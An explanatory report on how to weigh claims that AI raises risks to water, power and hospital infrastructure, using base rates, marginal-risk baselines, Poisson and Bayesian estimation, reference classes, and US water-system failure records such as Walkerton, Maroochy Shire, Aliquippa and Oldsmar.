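# Judging Claims of AI Risk to Infrastructure Against the Record of Ordinary Failures

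## Base rates, marginal risk and how failure records become a rate

Water systems, power grids and hospitals already failed at some rate before they used AI. The base rate is how often a kind of event happens per unit of exposure, before considering the particular case. Exposure is the denominator, such as system-years (one water system running for one year), customer-years, hospital-years or tasks performed. To know how much AI increases or reduces failures, a regulator or utility has to compare the failure rate with AI to the base rate without it.

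In August 2026, for example, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and four other federal agencies published a warning titled *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) are small industrial computers that run pumps, valves, breakers and similar equipment. They are part of operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that control physical equipment. The agencies reported that attackers were scanning the internet for poorly protected Siemens controllers and using AI to write scripts for breaking into them, with water and energy among the most targeted sectors. They judged that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required".

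The manager of a water utility could not tell from the advisory how much likelier an interruption of supply has become. It contains no count of attempts or break-ins, no number of controllers within reach, and no rate from the years before AI-written scripts. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, describes the activity as mostly reconnaissance, capability development and testing rather than confirmed destructive attacks. None of this makes the warning wrong, because the agencies wanted operators to take controllers off the internet, and that advice doesn't depend on a rate.

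The manager's question needs a base rate. Suppose AI triples the number of harmful intrusions. If utilities of this kind previously had one per 10,000 system-years, tripling adds two per 10,000, or one extra intrusion every 5,000 years at this utility. If they previously had one per 100 system-years, tripling adds one every 50 years. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, and therefore recommends stating the increase that AI causes in absolute terms, never only as a percentage.

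Negligent failures, insider failures and conventional attacks are all ordinary failures, but they need separate rates because AI affects them differently. A negligent failure comes from error, poor maintenance or omission, with no intent to harm, such as a corroded main, a valve left open or a backup generator that nobody tested. An insider failure is deliberate harm by a current or former employee or contractor using their access or knowledge. A conventional attack is deliberate physical or cyber harm by an outsider without significant help from AI. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory from April, attributes disruptions in several sectors to outsiders who reached internet-facing controllers. Those cases count as conventional attacks unless investigators show that AI gave the attackers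 significant help. A combined rate would hide AI's separate effects on each kind of failure. For example, a script-writing model may raise the rate of outside attacks and do nothing to a corroded main, while a model that monitors pressure readings may reveal the problem before the main bursts.

### Four kinds of claim

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued guidelines on AI for critical infrastructure in 2024, and Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure* lists the three types of risk in them: attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures in AI design and implementation. A fourth kind of claim is that data centres that train and run AI may add enough load to leave a grid short of electricity. Each of the four needs a different comparison.

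| Kind of claim | What to compare it with | Natural exposure |
|---|---|---|
| AI helping attackers | Conventional attacks and insider failures on the same kind of system | System-years |
| AI failing as an operator | Failures of the staff or older automation that did the job before | Tasks performed, or hours of operation |
| Attacks on AI components | Attacks on the non-AI component that would otherwise stand in that place | Component-years |
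| AI's demand for power | Supply shortfalls under the load expected without AI | Customer-years, or hours of peak demand |

The first kind, which the DHS categorizes as attacks using AI, includes cyber intrusions, planning and scaling physical attacks, and deceiving staff, according to IBM's *Inside the DHS's AI security guidelines for critical infrastructure*.

When AI replaces an existing process, it could raise or lower the risk. An AI system that doses chlorine will make mistakes, but so did the night operator it replaced. In *MARIA*, a framework from the Australian research agency CSIRO, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) start from the position that anyone replacing an existing process with AI must compare the two. They note that the correct answers needed to score either one are often missing, because outcomes arrive late, cost too much to establish, or are unknowable. They add that this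 problem is worst for long-standing systems that are considered safe by convention. A utility may not know how often its night operator got the dose slightly wrong.

Claims about attacks on AI components have a subtler version of the same problem. An attacker who feeds false readings to an AI controller might have been able to do the same to the controller it replaced, so only the added risk should be attributed to AI. The claim about power demand is the most familiar to engineers. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, describes failure as demand exceeding capacity, and a data centre adds to demand, drawing on the same reserve needed for heatwaves and electric heating.

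### Where "marginal risk" came from

Marginal risk is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it. Expected harm is the rate of events multiplied by their average size. For outages, size is usually measured in customer-hours, the number of customers without service multiplied by the hours they were without it. A utility with 0.10 outages a year averaging 2,000 customer-hours expects to lose 200 customer-hours a year. If AI raises the rate to 0.12 and the average size to 2,500, the expected loss rises to 300, so the marginal risk is 100 customer-hours a year. The higher rate alone, at the old size, would add only 40, so an analyst who looked only at the number of outages would miss more than half of the increase. Paté-Cornell cautions that an expected value is not enough for a decision maker who fears the extremes more than the average, which matters a great deal where rare,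 very large events make up much of the total harm.

The phrase "marginal risk" was used in nuclear and transport regulation before it reached AI. European transport regulators, for instance, apply a principle called GAMAB, from its French initials, which requires a new system to be at least as good overall as existing ones. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) made the phrase a standard term in AI policy. The paper addressed a narrower dispute over whether developers should publish their models' weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Some writers warned that open models could explain how to make pathogens, and others replied that the same facts were on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues thought the two sides were arguing past each other because neither had specified what the models were being compared with.

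"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" proposes a six-step framework for assessing the risk that open models add. The analyst first identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The second step is to assess the risk society already faces from that threat without open models, and the third is to assess its existing defences. In the fourth step, the analyst looks for evidence that open models add to the risk. A model that repeats biology from Wikipedia duplicates an existing risk, whereas one that produces abuse imagery faster than police can investigate it overwhelms an existing defence. The fifth step is to estimate how easily defenders can adapt, possibly with AI of their own, and the sixth is to state uncertainties and assumptions plainly. For infrastructure, the failure record provides the evidence for the second step.

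Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They also applied the steps to two cases themselves, one of which was the automated search for software vulnerabilities. Attackers already had fuzzers (programs that bombard software with odd inputs until something breaks), and defenders could run the same tools first. The researchers knew of no malicious user who had succeeded at this with an open model, and they rated the marginal risk low. That rating assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools and the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically.

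The February 2024 finding is now dated. A year later, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) reported in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* that real attackers had begun using language models to find vulnerabilities, and by August 2026 attackers were targeting water and power controllers with AI-written scripts. The framework has held up better than the rating, but Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that it does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot account for dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

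Since 2024, people have changed the baseline they subtract to estimate marginal risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes four baselines in use: human performance on a task, the state of the world at an earlier date, a company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred in some way to the competitor baseline. Some of those policies allow a company to relax its safeguards if a rival has released a comparably capable model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to allow weaker safety measures because another airline has killed more people.

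*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reduces the choice of baseline to two. A pre-AI baseline is a world with, say, 2023-level technology, and a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. If each new model raised the rate of successful intrusions by 10% over the previous one, every release would look tolerable against a post-AI baseline, but after ten releases the rate would be 2.6 times its original level. Critics call this the boiling frog problem. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) raises the same worry, as does *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which traces it to baselines that shift from year to year and differ from company to company.

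The LessWrong forum post *marginal risk is bs* makes the harsher objection that the concept excuses recklessness whatever the baseline. The arithmetic gives it some support. If three companies each have an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 99.2%. Without one of the companies it is still 96%, so each can truthfully report a marginal risk of 3.2 percentage points. But marginal risk measures only what one more source of harm adds, and judging whether the three should carry on requires the total risk.

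Recent practice has not converged. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) still recommends comparing an open release with existing tools and proprietary models, but notes that most evaluations do not do so systematically. It also treats comparison at release as insufficient, since users can modify an open model afterwards. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) comes closest to what a utility needs. It first estimates every parameter of a scenario for a world without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert review, and then estimates the same parameters with the models in use. It acknowledges that no such baseline exists for scenarios in which AI escapes control.

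Even a pre-AI baseline needs correcting, because the right comparison is with what would have happened without AI. A utility's record from 2015 to 2022 is evidence about that, but since then pipes have aged, engineers have connected more controllers to the internet, and some governments have become more willing to attack them. Each of these changes would have affected the failure rate even without AI.

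### From a record to a rate

Turning a failure record into a rate starts with defining which events count. For a regional water supplier, an event might be a loss of supply to at least 1,000 customers for at least four hours. The same logbook might contain two events at that threshold and fifteen at 100 customers, so a rate calculated at one threshold can't be used to judge AI claims made at another. For example, a report of "attacks" that includes every failed login can't be compared with a baseline of four-hour outages.

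The next step is to count the failures, ideally from a failure register, an official record that operators must fill in under reporting rules. Suppose the register shows two events at one supplier in 20 years. Dividing by exposure gives 0.1 events per utility-year. If the supplier served 25,000 customers on average, the exposure is also 500,000 customer-years, and the rate is 4 per million customer-years. Both rates are correct, but the first is for the supplier's manager and the second is for someone comparing suppliers of different sizes. Reliability engineers usually state risk per year because, as MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* explains, a fixed interval keeps estimates bounded and consistent. The reviewer, a former ExxonMobil engineer, adds that engineers in industry can usually draw on years if not decades of failure data, whereas AI laboratories have benchmarks.

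The last part is the uncertainty, and with two events there is plenty of it. The standard tool is the Poisson model, which treats events as independent of one another and equally likely at any time. If the true rate is λ per year and the record runs for T years, the chance of seeing exactly k events is

P(k) = e^(−λT) × (λT)^k / k!

With a true rate of 0.1 failures a year and a 20-year record, the expected count is 2. The chance of seeing none is 13.5%, and the chance of seeing four or more is about 14%. Three suppliers with identical pipes and the same true failure rate could therefore easily report zero, two and four failures, and a journalist could write a story about the third when the difference was due to chance.

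Bayesian statistics infers the rate λ from the count of events. It starts with a prior, a distribution that describes what the analyst believes about λ before looking at the record. For Poisson counts, the convenient choice is a gamma distribution with shape a, rate parameter b and mean a/b. After k events in T years, the updated belief is another gamma distribution, with shape a + k and rate parameter b + T. An analyst who wants to put in as little prior opinion as possible often uses the Jeffreys prior, which here has a shape of 0.5 and a rate parameter of 0. Two events in 20 years then give a shape of 2.5 and a rate parameter of 20, so the mean of λ is 2.5/20 = 0.125 events a year.

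That is a little above the raw 0.1, but the spread matters more. The central 95% of the updated distribution runs from about 0.02 to about 0.32 events a year, or from about one loss of service in 50 years to about one in three. If someone claims that AI will double this supplier's outages, the claimed increase is well within the existing uncertainty.

### When nothing has happened yet

Many of the events people fear from AI have never been recorded, and intuition is especially unreliable for such events. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) restates for doctors a formula usually known as the rule of three. If none of n patients has had a complication, and n is above roughly 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. A similar rule applies to rates. Under the Poisson model, the probability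 of no events in T years at a rate λ is e^(−λT). Setting this equal to 5% gives λT ≈ 2.996, so the upper limit for the rate is about 3/T.

Ten years without a serious failure therefore still allow a true rate of about 0.3 a year, or one failure every three or four years. Two such years with a new AI controller rule out, at this level of confidence, only rates above 1.5 a year. Paté-Cornell describes the crew of the BP well in the Gulf of Mexico, who had lived through several near misses before 2010 and hoped that no catastrophic failure would happen while they were there, since none had happened yet.

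The rule is a useful check on complacency but a poor estimate of the failure rate. Someone who takes 0.3 as the rate will overstate most risks. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that multiplying several upper limits compounds the pessimism beyond the intended 5%, and that mixing limits with ordinary estimates makes comparisons incoherent. For example, a familiar pump with two failures in 100 years gets a rate of 0.02 a year, while a new controller with no failures in ten years gets 0.3, so the controller ranks as riskier almost entirely because it is new.

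A prior distribution avoids this, but the result then depends on which prior is chosen. After ten years with no events, the Jeffreys prior gives a mean of 0.05 events a year and a 95% upper limit of about 0.19. A flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible at the start, gives a mean of 0.1 and an upper limit of 0.3. Both priors are meant to contain no information, yet one gives twice the mean of the other. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue from such conflicts that analysts should stop looking for a neutral prior and use what they know. In their words, it is "better to be candid than conservative". For a utility, that knowledge is usually the record of other utilities. If they average 0.02 events a year, a common choice is a gamma prior with that mean and a shape of one half, which makes its rate parameter 25.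 Ten years without an event then lower the mean to 0.5/35, or about 0.014. This estimate is usable, but it depends on having chosen the right utilities for comparison.

### Three classes for one utility

A base rate is calculated from a set of past cases called its reference class, and every utility belongs to many reference classes. For example, a small town might want to know the yearly chance that an outsider takes over a pump in its water system, which has a controller that anyone can reach from the internet. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is realistic.

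Suppose the country has 50,000 water systems and the register shows ten such events in five years. That is ten events in 250,000 system-years, or 0.00004 per system per year, which is one event every 25,000 years for a given system. A narrower class, the 400 small systems with internet-facing controllers, had eight of the ten events. Its rate is eight in 2,000 system-years, or 0.004 a year, a hundred times higher. The third class, the town's own record, shows no events in 20 years, which by the rule of three is consistent with any rate up to 0.15 a year.

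Each figure is a correct calculation. The broad class has a long record but is full of systems unlike this one, while the town's own history is fully relevant but contains very little data. The gamma update shows that the town's record can't settle the choice between the broad and narrow classes. With a prior from the narrow class, 20 clean years lower the mean only from 0.0040 to 0.0034, and with a prior from the broad class, the mean hardly changes. Even if the town had suffered one takeover in those 20 years, the two priors would still give estimates that differ by a factor of more than eighty.

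Philosophers call this the reference class problem. An event may fall under many descriptions, and its probability can change with the description. The problem arises for the view that probabilities are frequencies, but accounts that treat probability as a degree of belief or a physical tendency face their own versions, at least if they are to guide belief in any definite way. One response is to concede that a takeover has no single probability, only a probability given that the system is small, online and so on. This clarifies the concept but doesn't help the town, because someone still has to decide which conditions to use.

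*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that purely statistical tools can keep the problem small when one makes many predictions at once, though they cannot solve it for a single case. A national regulator setting inspection priorities for 50,000 systems can test one classification against another and keep whichever predicts better. The town manager has only one system, so he or she cannot run that test. The honest course is to report the rates under two or three defensible classes and to prefer the narrow one when there is a known mechanism behind it. Here, that supports classifying systems by internet exposure rather than by county.

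The AI part of a claim also needs its own reference class. An AI-written script for a Siemens controller could be grouped with earlier cyberattacks on operational technology, or with hacking tools that lowered the skill an attacker needed, such as the free penetration-testing program Metasploit. Those histories may well suggest different levels of risk, and advocates on each side tend to cite one of them.

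### Borrowing losses from similar failures

When a new system has no record of its own, engineers have long used the record of a similar one. According to Paté-Cornell, the designers of the first nuclear power plants relied on experience with the reactors in the US Navy's early submarines. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) adapts this practice to AI with two versions of a lookalike distribution. A lookalike distribution is the spread of failures or losses from a comparable non-AI process, used in place of the AI process's own distribution until the AI process has produced enough data.

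The first keeps the old distribution for ordinary days and bolts on a separate one for disasters. With probability 1 − ε the loss comes from the known distribution F, say the outage times of conventional pump automation. With a small probability ε it comes from a second distribution F_Z that allows extreme values. The combined distribution is

F_AI(t) = (1 − ε) × F(t) + ε × F_Z(t)

Suppose outages under conventional automation last two hours on average, extreme outages would last 100 hours, and ε, the share of outages under AI that are extreme, is 1%. The average outage then rises to 2.98 hours, an increase of almost 50%, although 99 in every 100 outages are the same as before. The estimate of added harm depends mostly on ε, which at first comes from expert judgement about how prone AI is to rare, strange failures. Data would correct that judgement slowly. By the rule of three, it takes about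 300 outages without an extreme one to say with 95% confidence that ε is below 1%, which would take 60 years at a utility with five outages a year.

In the second version, the analyst first assumes that AI fails the way the old component did. As AI failures come in, the analyst re-estimates the parameters, tests whether the shape of the distribution still fits, and switches to one with a heavier tail if it doesn't. This version is better for frequent small failures, where data arrive fast. For rare large failures, it in effect assumes that AI adds no risk until a disaster happens.

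Perrier tried the approach on a simulated warehouse and delivery business, running it with no AI, partial AI and full AI and comparing the chance that total losses pass a given level. The simulation shows that the calculations work, but not that any particular old process resembles AI. The most likely mismatch is in how failures cluster. Ordinary pumps mostly break one at a time, but fifty utilities that all run the same AI model may fail together. This is a common-mode failure, in which many systems go down because they share a component, a supplier or a model. Perrier can represent such links with copulas, which are functions that combine separate distributions into a joint one, but the strength of the links can't be estimated from the records of old pumps.

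### How long a change takes to show

Without modelling, it would take longer than anyone will wait to tell whether failures are increasing at most individual utilities. Suppose a region has a well-established baseline of 5 serious failures a year and AI raises it to 7, a large increase of 40%. Even if the rate had stayed at 5, chance alone would produce 7 or more failures in about one year out of four, so a single year with 7 failures would not show that the rate had risen.

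The usual standard for a test is a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and an 80% chance of noticing when something has (its power). A handy fact about Poisson counts makes the calculation short: the square root of the count has a standard deviation of about one half, whatever the rate. The number of years needed to tell a new rate λ₁ from a known old rate λ₀ is then roughly

n = [ (1.96 + 0.84) / (2 × (√λ₁ − √λ₀)) ]²

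where 1.96 belongs to the two-sided 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% power. For 5 and 7 this gives 11.7, or about 12 years. Over 12 years the old rate predicts 60 failures and the new one 84. The test sounds the alarm at 77, a total that the new rate reaches about four times in five.

| Old rate per year | New rate per year | Years of counting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.5 | about 165 |
| 5 | 7 | about 12 |
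| 5 | 10 | a little over 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | about 117 |
| 50 | 70 | a little over 1 |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the old rate is known exactly and that failures are independent. If the old rate has to be estimated from an equally long stretch of earlier records, each stretch must be about 23 years. Storms and shared suppliers also cause clusters of failures, and if the variance of the yearly counts is twice their mean, the waiting time roughly doubles. AI changes so quickly that the scripts of the twelfth year would have little in common with those of the first, and the pipes, staff and reporting rules would also have changed. Even after detecting a rise, analysts could not tell from it which failures AI had caused. Two in every seven failures would be in excess of the old rate (the excess fraction), but AI might have contributed to many more (the etiologic fraction).

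National bodies can detect a change sooner by pooling regions, as the last row of the table shows. Ten regions like this one have 50 failures a year between them, and a rise to 70 becomes visible in about 14 months. But pooling raises the reference class problem, because the combined count is meaningful only if the regions are similar enough.

The other way to get bigger numbers is to count something more common than failures. Paté-Cornell urges analysts to use precursors and near misses, and for attacks the obvious precursor is the attempted intrusion. With a register of 500 attempts a year, analysts could detect a rise of only 10% in about 20 months. But the number of attempts alone doesn't determine the harm. Uplift, the increase that AI brings to an attacker, can come as more attempts, a higher share of successes or greater damage from each success. Attempts could double because novices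 now have scripts, though most fail at the password, or they could hold steady while a few skilled attackers get much further in. Analysts therefore have to estimate the share of attempts that succeed and the damage that follows, with AI and without it, and there are so few successes that these estimates again rest on small counts.

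## Water: how often systems fail, and from what causes

The United States has about 152,000 public water systems, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*. This total is the usual denominator for national rates, but most of these systems don't supply homes year-round. US law defines a public water system as almost anything that pipes drinking water to 15 connections, or to 25 people for 60 days a year. *Threats to Drinking Water Call for Stronger Regulation and Enforcement*, from EDGI, a network of researchers who track federal environmental data, lists 76,410 systems of the campground type and 16,941 of the school type. Only about 50,000 are community systems, which supply homes year-round and reach about 90% of the population, according to *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative* from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which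 regulates all public water systems. Official totals range from 144,000 to 152,000 depending on the year and the query. That variation barely changes the rates, but dividing by community systems alone roughly triples them.

### Broken mains and boil-water notices

The most common failure is a broken main, but no national register records these breaks. Graham Sustainability Institute's *Drinking Water Advisories* found that only Wisconsin publishes breaks for each system, so the best figure comes from a survey. *Water Main Break Rates in the USA and Canada* (Barfuss, 2023) collected responses from 802 utilities with about 400,000 miles of pipe, 17% of the two countries' total. These utilities had 11.1 breaks per 100 miles a year, or about 7 per 100 km. At that rate, the estimated 2.33 million miles of pipe in both countries would have 260,000 breaks a year, about 244,000 of them in the United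 States. The US total averages 1.6 breaks a year per water system, or nearly five if only community systems are counted.

The break rate is more certain than the national total, which depends on an estimate of how much pipe there is. The utilities in the survey serve 287 people per mile of pipe. At that density, the US population would need only 1.16 million miles, about half of EPA's estimate of 2.2 million. Barfuss plausibly attributes the gap to the many very small systems, which have few customers per mile, but if EPA's estimate is too high, the total could be closer to 130,000 breaks a year. The PVC pipe trade association paid part of the survey's cost, which is more of a concern for the comparison of materials than for the overall rate. The survey found 2.9 breaks per 100 miles for PVC and 28.6 for cast iron, but part of that difference is due to age, since 86% of the cast iron is more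 than 50 years old.

The 2018 edition of the survey reported 14.0 breaks per 100 miles, so the rate fell by a fifth while the number of respondents nearly tripled. Barfuss attributes the drop to the replacement of old cast iron and asbestos cement, though some of it may reflect a different set of utilities responding. Either way, a change that large between editions would hide any effect, good or bad, that AI is likely to have on pipes for years to come.

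Most of these breaks are negligent failures, although frost causes some of them. "Negligent" sounds harsher than the facts, because utilities told Barfuss that 19.4% of their mains are past their useful lives and still in the ground for lack of money to replace them.

When a main breaks, pressure drops and dirty water can seep in, so the utility may tell its customers to boil their water. EPA's *National Occurrence and Causes of Boil Water Advisories in the United States* (2024) gives counts for 2021 that add up to 4,036 advisories. Main breaks, repairs and lost pressure caused 3,221 of them, or 80%. Contamination, the risk of it or failed treatment caused 256, and natural disasters caused 57. The cause of 454 is unknown. None of EPA's six categories is for deliberate interference, so an attack that made a town's system lose pressure would probably be counted with the main breaks.

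The total is far too low. Only 20 states answered the request for information, and EPA filled the gaps from websites and news reports. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Explaining Boil Water Advisories* cites an older count of nearly 21,000 notices for 2012 to 2014, or about 7,000 a year. Texas alone issues around 1,000 a year, according to a study described in Environment America's *Boil water notices*. Kentucky recorded 36,673 advisories at 378 systems from 2004 to 2020, which is more than 2,100 a year in a state with just over 1% of the US population. At Kentucky's rate, the country would have well over 100,000 a year, but states differ in what triggers an advisory, so that isn't a good national estimate either. With a baseline that may be wrong by a factor of 25, an analyst can't test a claim that AI has raised the number of advisories by half.

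The mix of causes is more reliable than the count, because Canada's mix is similar. The Government of Canada (2024) attributed 87% of advisories in 2023 to equipment and process problems, 2% to *E. coli* and 11% to other microbiological findings. Its data cover less than half of the population.

### Violations and outbreaks

EPA's register of drinking-water violations is the best American record of failures, because states must report to it. The newest edition of EPA's *Providing Safe Drinking Water in America* covers 2023, when 148,541 systems were active. Of these, 6,045 (4%) had at least one health-based violation, meaning a contaminant exceeded its limit or the system failed to treat its water as required. The rate is higher for community systems alone. Almost 3,000 of the 50,000 had such a violation in fiscal 2022, and those systems served about 22 million people.

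The count depends heavily on the severity threshold. In 2023, 40,982 systems had at least one violation of any kind, including late paperwork, nearly seven times as many as under the stricter threshold. Counting violations rather than systems gives more than 10 million between 2001 and 2024, or about 427,000 a year, according to EDGI. All of these figures are correct, so a writer can choose among them to make AI look like a small addition to an already failing sector or a large addition to a safe one.

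The 4% is also a minimum, because one system in five missed a monitoring or reporting requirement in 2023, and a system that doesn't test its water can't detect contaminants in it. In mid-June 2026, about a year and a half after the end of 2024, EPA's newest figures were still those for 2023. With the same lag, the figures for 2026, the year of the AI-written scripts, would not appear before the middle of 2028.

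Illness is the outcome that matters most, and few recorded outbreaks come from a utility's failure. *Surveillance of Waterborne Disease Outbreaks Associated with Drinking Water*, by Kunz, Lawinger and colleagues, covers 214 outbreaks that state health departments reported to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from 2015 to 2020, each with at least two linked cases. They involved 2,140 illnesses and 88 deaths. Public systems supplied the water in 172 of the outbreaks, which is about 29 a year or one per 5,300 system-years. But *Legionella*, the bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease, caused 160 of the 172, and it grows mainly in the plumbing of hospitals, hotels and other buildings, beyond the utility's meter. The other 12 amount to one per 76,000 system-years. Because of chance alone, the true expected number over six years could be anywhere between about 6 and 21.

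States report outbreaks voluntarily, and only 28 reported any. CDC's *Drinking Water Facts and Stats* estimates that germs in drinking water make at least 1.1 million Americans ill every year, about 3,000 times the number of recorded outbreak cases. Most people who get sick from tap water are never counted in an investigated outbreak.

A few very large outbreaks also account for much of the harm. One outbreak at an amusement park that drew its water from a badly built private well caused 693 of the 2,140 illnesses. An outbreak in a small Canadian town in 2000 made more people ill than all 214 of these outbreaks combined.

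### Walkerton, from the first lapse to the illness

Walkerton, Ontario, had 4,800 residents and three wells. *Report of the Walkerton Inquiry* (O'Connor, 2002) traces the failure back more than twenty years. In the late 1970s the province's environment ministry approved Well 5, which drew water from fractured rock only five to eight metres below the surface. Its vulnerability to surface water was documented from the start. Provincial rules later called for continuous monitoring of chlorine and cloudiness at wells of this type, but the ministry never made Walkerton install the monitors.

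The town's operators made this worse. Some of the chlorine is used up as it kills bacteria, so the amount left over, called the residual, shows whether contamination is overwhelming the dose. For more than 20 years the operators skipped this measurement on most days and wrote invented figures in the log. They believed the water was safe and often drank it untreated at the wells. Some residents had also complained about the taste of chlorine.

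The province and the utility's commissioners each missed a later chance to catch the problem. In 1996 budget cuts ended government laboratory testing for towns, and the province did not require private laboratories to send bad results straight to health officials. In 1998 a ministry inspector reported *E. coli* in treated water, but the commissioners accepted the general manager's promise to fix the problems and never checked.

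In late April 2000 a farmer spread manure near Well 5, following accepted practice. Between 8 and 12 May, 134 mm of rain fell, and bacteria entered the system on or shortly after 12 May. Nobody measured the chlorine residual over the next three days. On 17 May a private laboratory told the general manager, Stan Koebel, that samples were contaminated, but did not tell the authorities. Children were in hospital the next day. On 19 May the local health unit asked Koebel about the water. He wanted to hide that he had run another well without a chlorinator, so he said he thought the water was okay. The health unit issued a boil-water advisory on 21 May, after a hospital laboratory had identified the bacterium in a patient. The first person died the next day. In total, seven people died and more than 2,300 fell ill.

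O'Connor also estimated what would have happened without each lapse. Continuous monitors would have prevented the outbreak. Daily chlorine readings would very likely have made it much smaller, and an honest answer on 19 May would have prevented 300 to 400 illnesses. These effects overlap, so nobody can divide the 2,300 illnesses among the people responsible. The estimates took nine months of hearings and 114 witnesses, and very few failures are investigated that thoroughly.

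Koebel lied, but O'Connor found that he did not mean to put anyone at risk, so Walkerton counts as a negligent failure, not an insider failure. An AI system monitoring the chlorine in Well 5 would have saved lives, but so would the kind of ordinary alarm the rules already required. It is therefore fairer to judge the AI system's benefit against that alarm than against what was in place.

### Two former workers

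A few weeks before Walkerton, a different kind of failure was ending in Maroochy Shire, Queensland. *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, by Abrams and Weiss, describes how Vitek Boden had supervised a contractor's installation of radio-controlled equipment at the council's 142 sewage pumping stations. He resigned in December 1999, and in January the council turned down his request for a job. Starting in February, pumps stopped, alarms failed to report and stations lost contact with the central computer.

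Staff first blamed installation errors and reinstalled the software, but the settings kept changing. An investigator noticed that the bad commands seemed to come from station 14, which was working properly. He renumbered the real station so that he would know any command still arriving from 14 was fake. The intruder then switched to another number. On 23 April, police stopped Boden's car and found a stolen control computer, a laptop and a radio tuned to the council's frequencies. He had driven around the area at least 46 times and spilled 800,000 litres of raw sewage into parks and rivers. The case counts as an insider failure because Boden's knowledge came from the contract, although he was never a council employee.

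The American case is smaller. In January 2018 a rural water district in Ellsworth County, Kansas, hired a young man whose duties included monitoring the plant after hours through a remote login. He resigned a year later. He admitted using the remote login to shut the plant down on 27 March 2019, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Kansas Man Pleads Guilty to Water Facility Tampering*, and Sunflower State Radio's *Former Ellsworth County water plant worker charged with tampering* (2021) adds that he also turned off a filter. The indictment, as the Department of Justice described it, alleged that he intended to harm the district, but the computer charge he pleaded guilty to was reckless damage. The remote login still worked for him two months after he left, so the utility's failure to cut off his access was part of the cause.

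### Aliquippa, Oldsmar and a very short list

The clearest conventional attack on a US water system before 2026 took place at Aliquippa, in western Pennsylvania. On 25 November 2023 a group calling itself CyberAv3ngers, which US agencies link to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, took over a PLC at a booster station that regulated water pressure for two nearby townships. The attackers put an anti-Israel message on the screen of the controller, which was made by the Israeli company Unitronics. An alarm sounded, staff switched to manual operation and the water kept flowing. The group had looked for Unitronics controllers exposed to the internet, many of which still used the factory password, 1111. Federal agencies eventually counted at least 75 compromised devices in the campaign, at least 34 of them in the US water and wastewater sector.

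On 5 February 2021, an operator at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical used to control acidity, jump from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. He immediately changed it back. The county sheriff said the plant had been hacked, and for two years officials and security companies cited the incident as the standard example of a near-disaster. In 2023 the former city manager called it a "non-event" and said the investigation had pointed to an employee's mistake. The FBI said it had not been able to confirm that a targeted outside intrusion had started the incident.

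Suppose an analyst counted only two cases, Oldsmar and Aliquippa, in which outsiders reached the controls of a US drinking-water plant between 2019 and 2023. Two cases in 760,000 system-years is a rate of one per 380,000, and removing Oldsmar halves it. If there were ten such attacks in the next five years, the analyst would report a fivefold rise with Oldsmar in the baseline and a tenfold rise without it. Reclassifying Oldsmar as negligence, however, would add only one to a count in the hundreds of thousands, which nobody would notice. Maroochy Shire was reclassified in the opposite direction, from faulty installation to crime, only because one investigator was persistent.

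If each controller counts as an event, removing Oldsmar barely matters, because the total only falls from 35 to 34. But counting this way creates a worse problem, because one group hit all 34 devices with the same method over a short period. The Poisson model requires independent events, and these are closer to a single common-mode failure, since the utilities had all bought the same product and left it in the same state.

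Longer lists of incidents exist, but they don't show how often incidents occur. *A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Water Sector* (2020) noted that no public compilation of such incidents was available, and analysed fifteen selected cases. Idaho National Laboratory had earlier reviewed several databases of control-system incidents and concluded that the limited information "provides little support to future risk estimates".

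### What inspectors found

The intrusions at Aliquippa and Ellsworth County both relied on security gaps that the utilities had left open, and EPA inspections suggest that such gaps are common. In a May 2024 enforcement alert, EPA reported that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic legal requirements on risk assessments and emergency plans. Some had never changed default passwords. Others used one login for all staff or had not cut off former employees' access. The inspected systems were not a random sample, and many of the violations concerned missing documents, so the 70% figure is not an estimate of how many systems are easy to hack.

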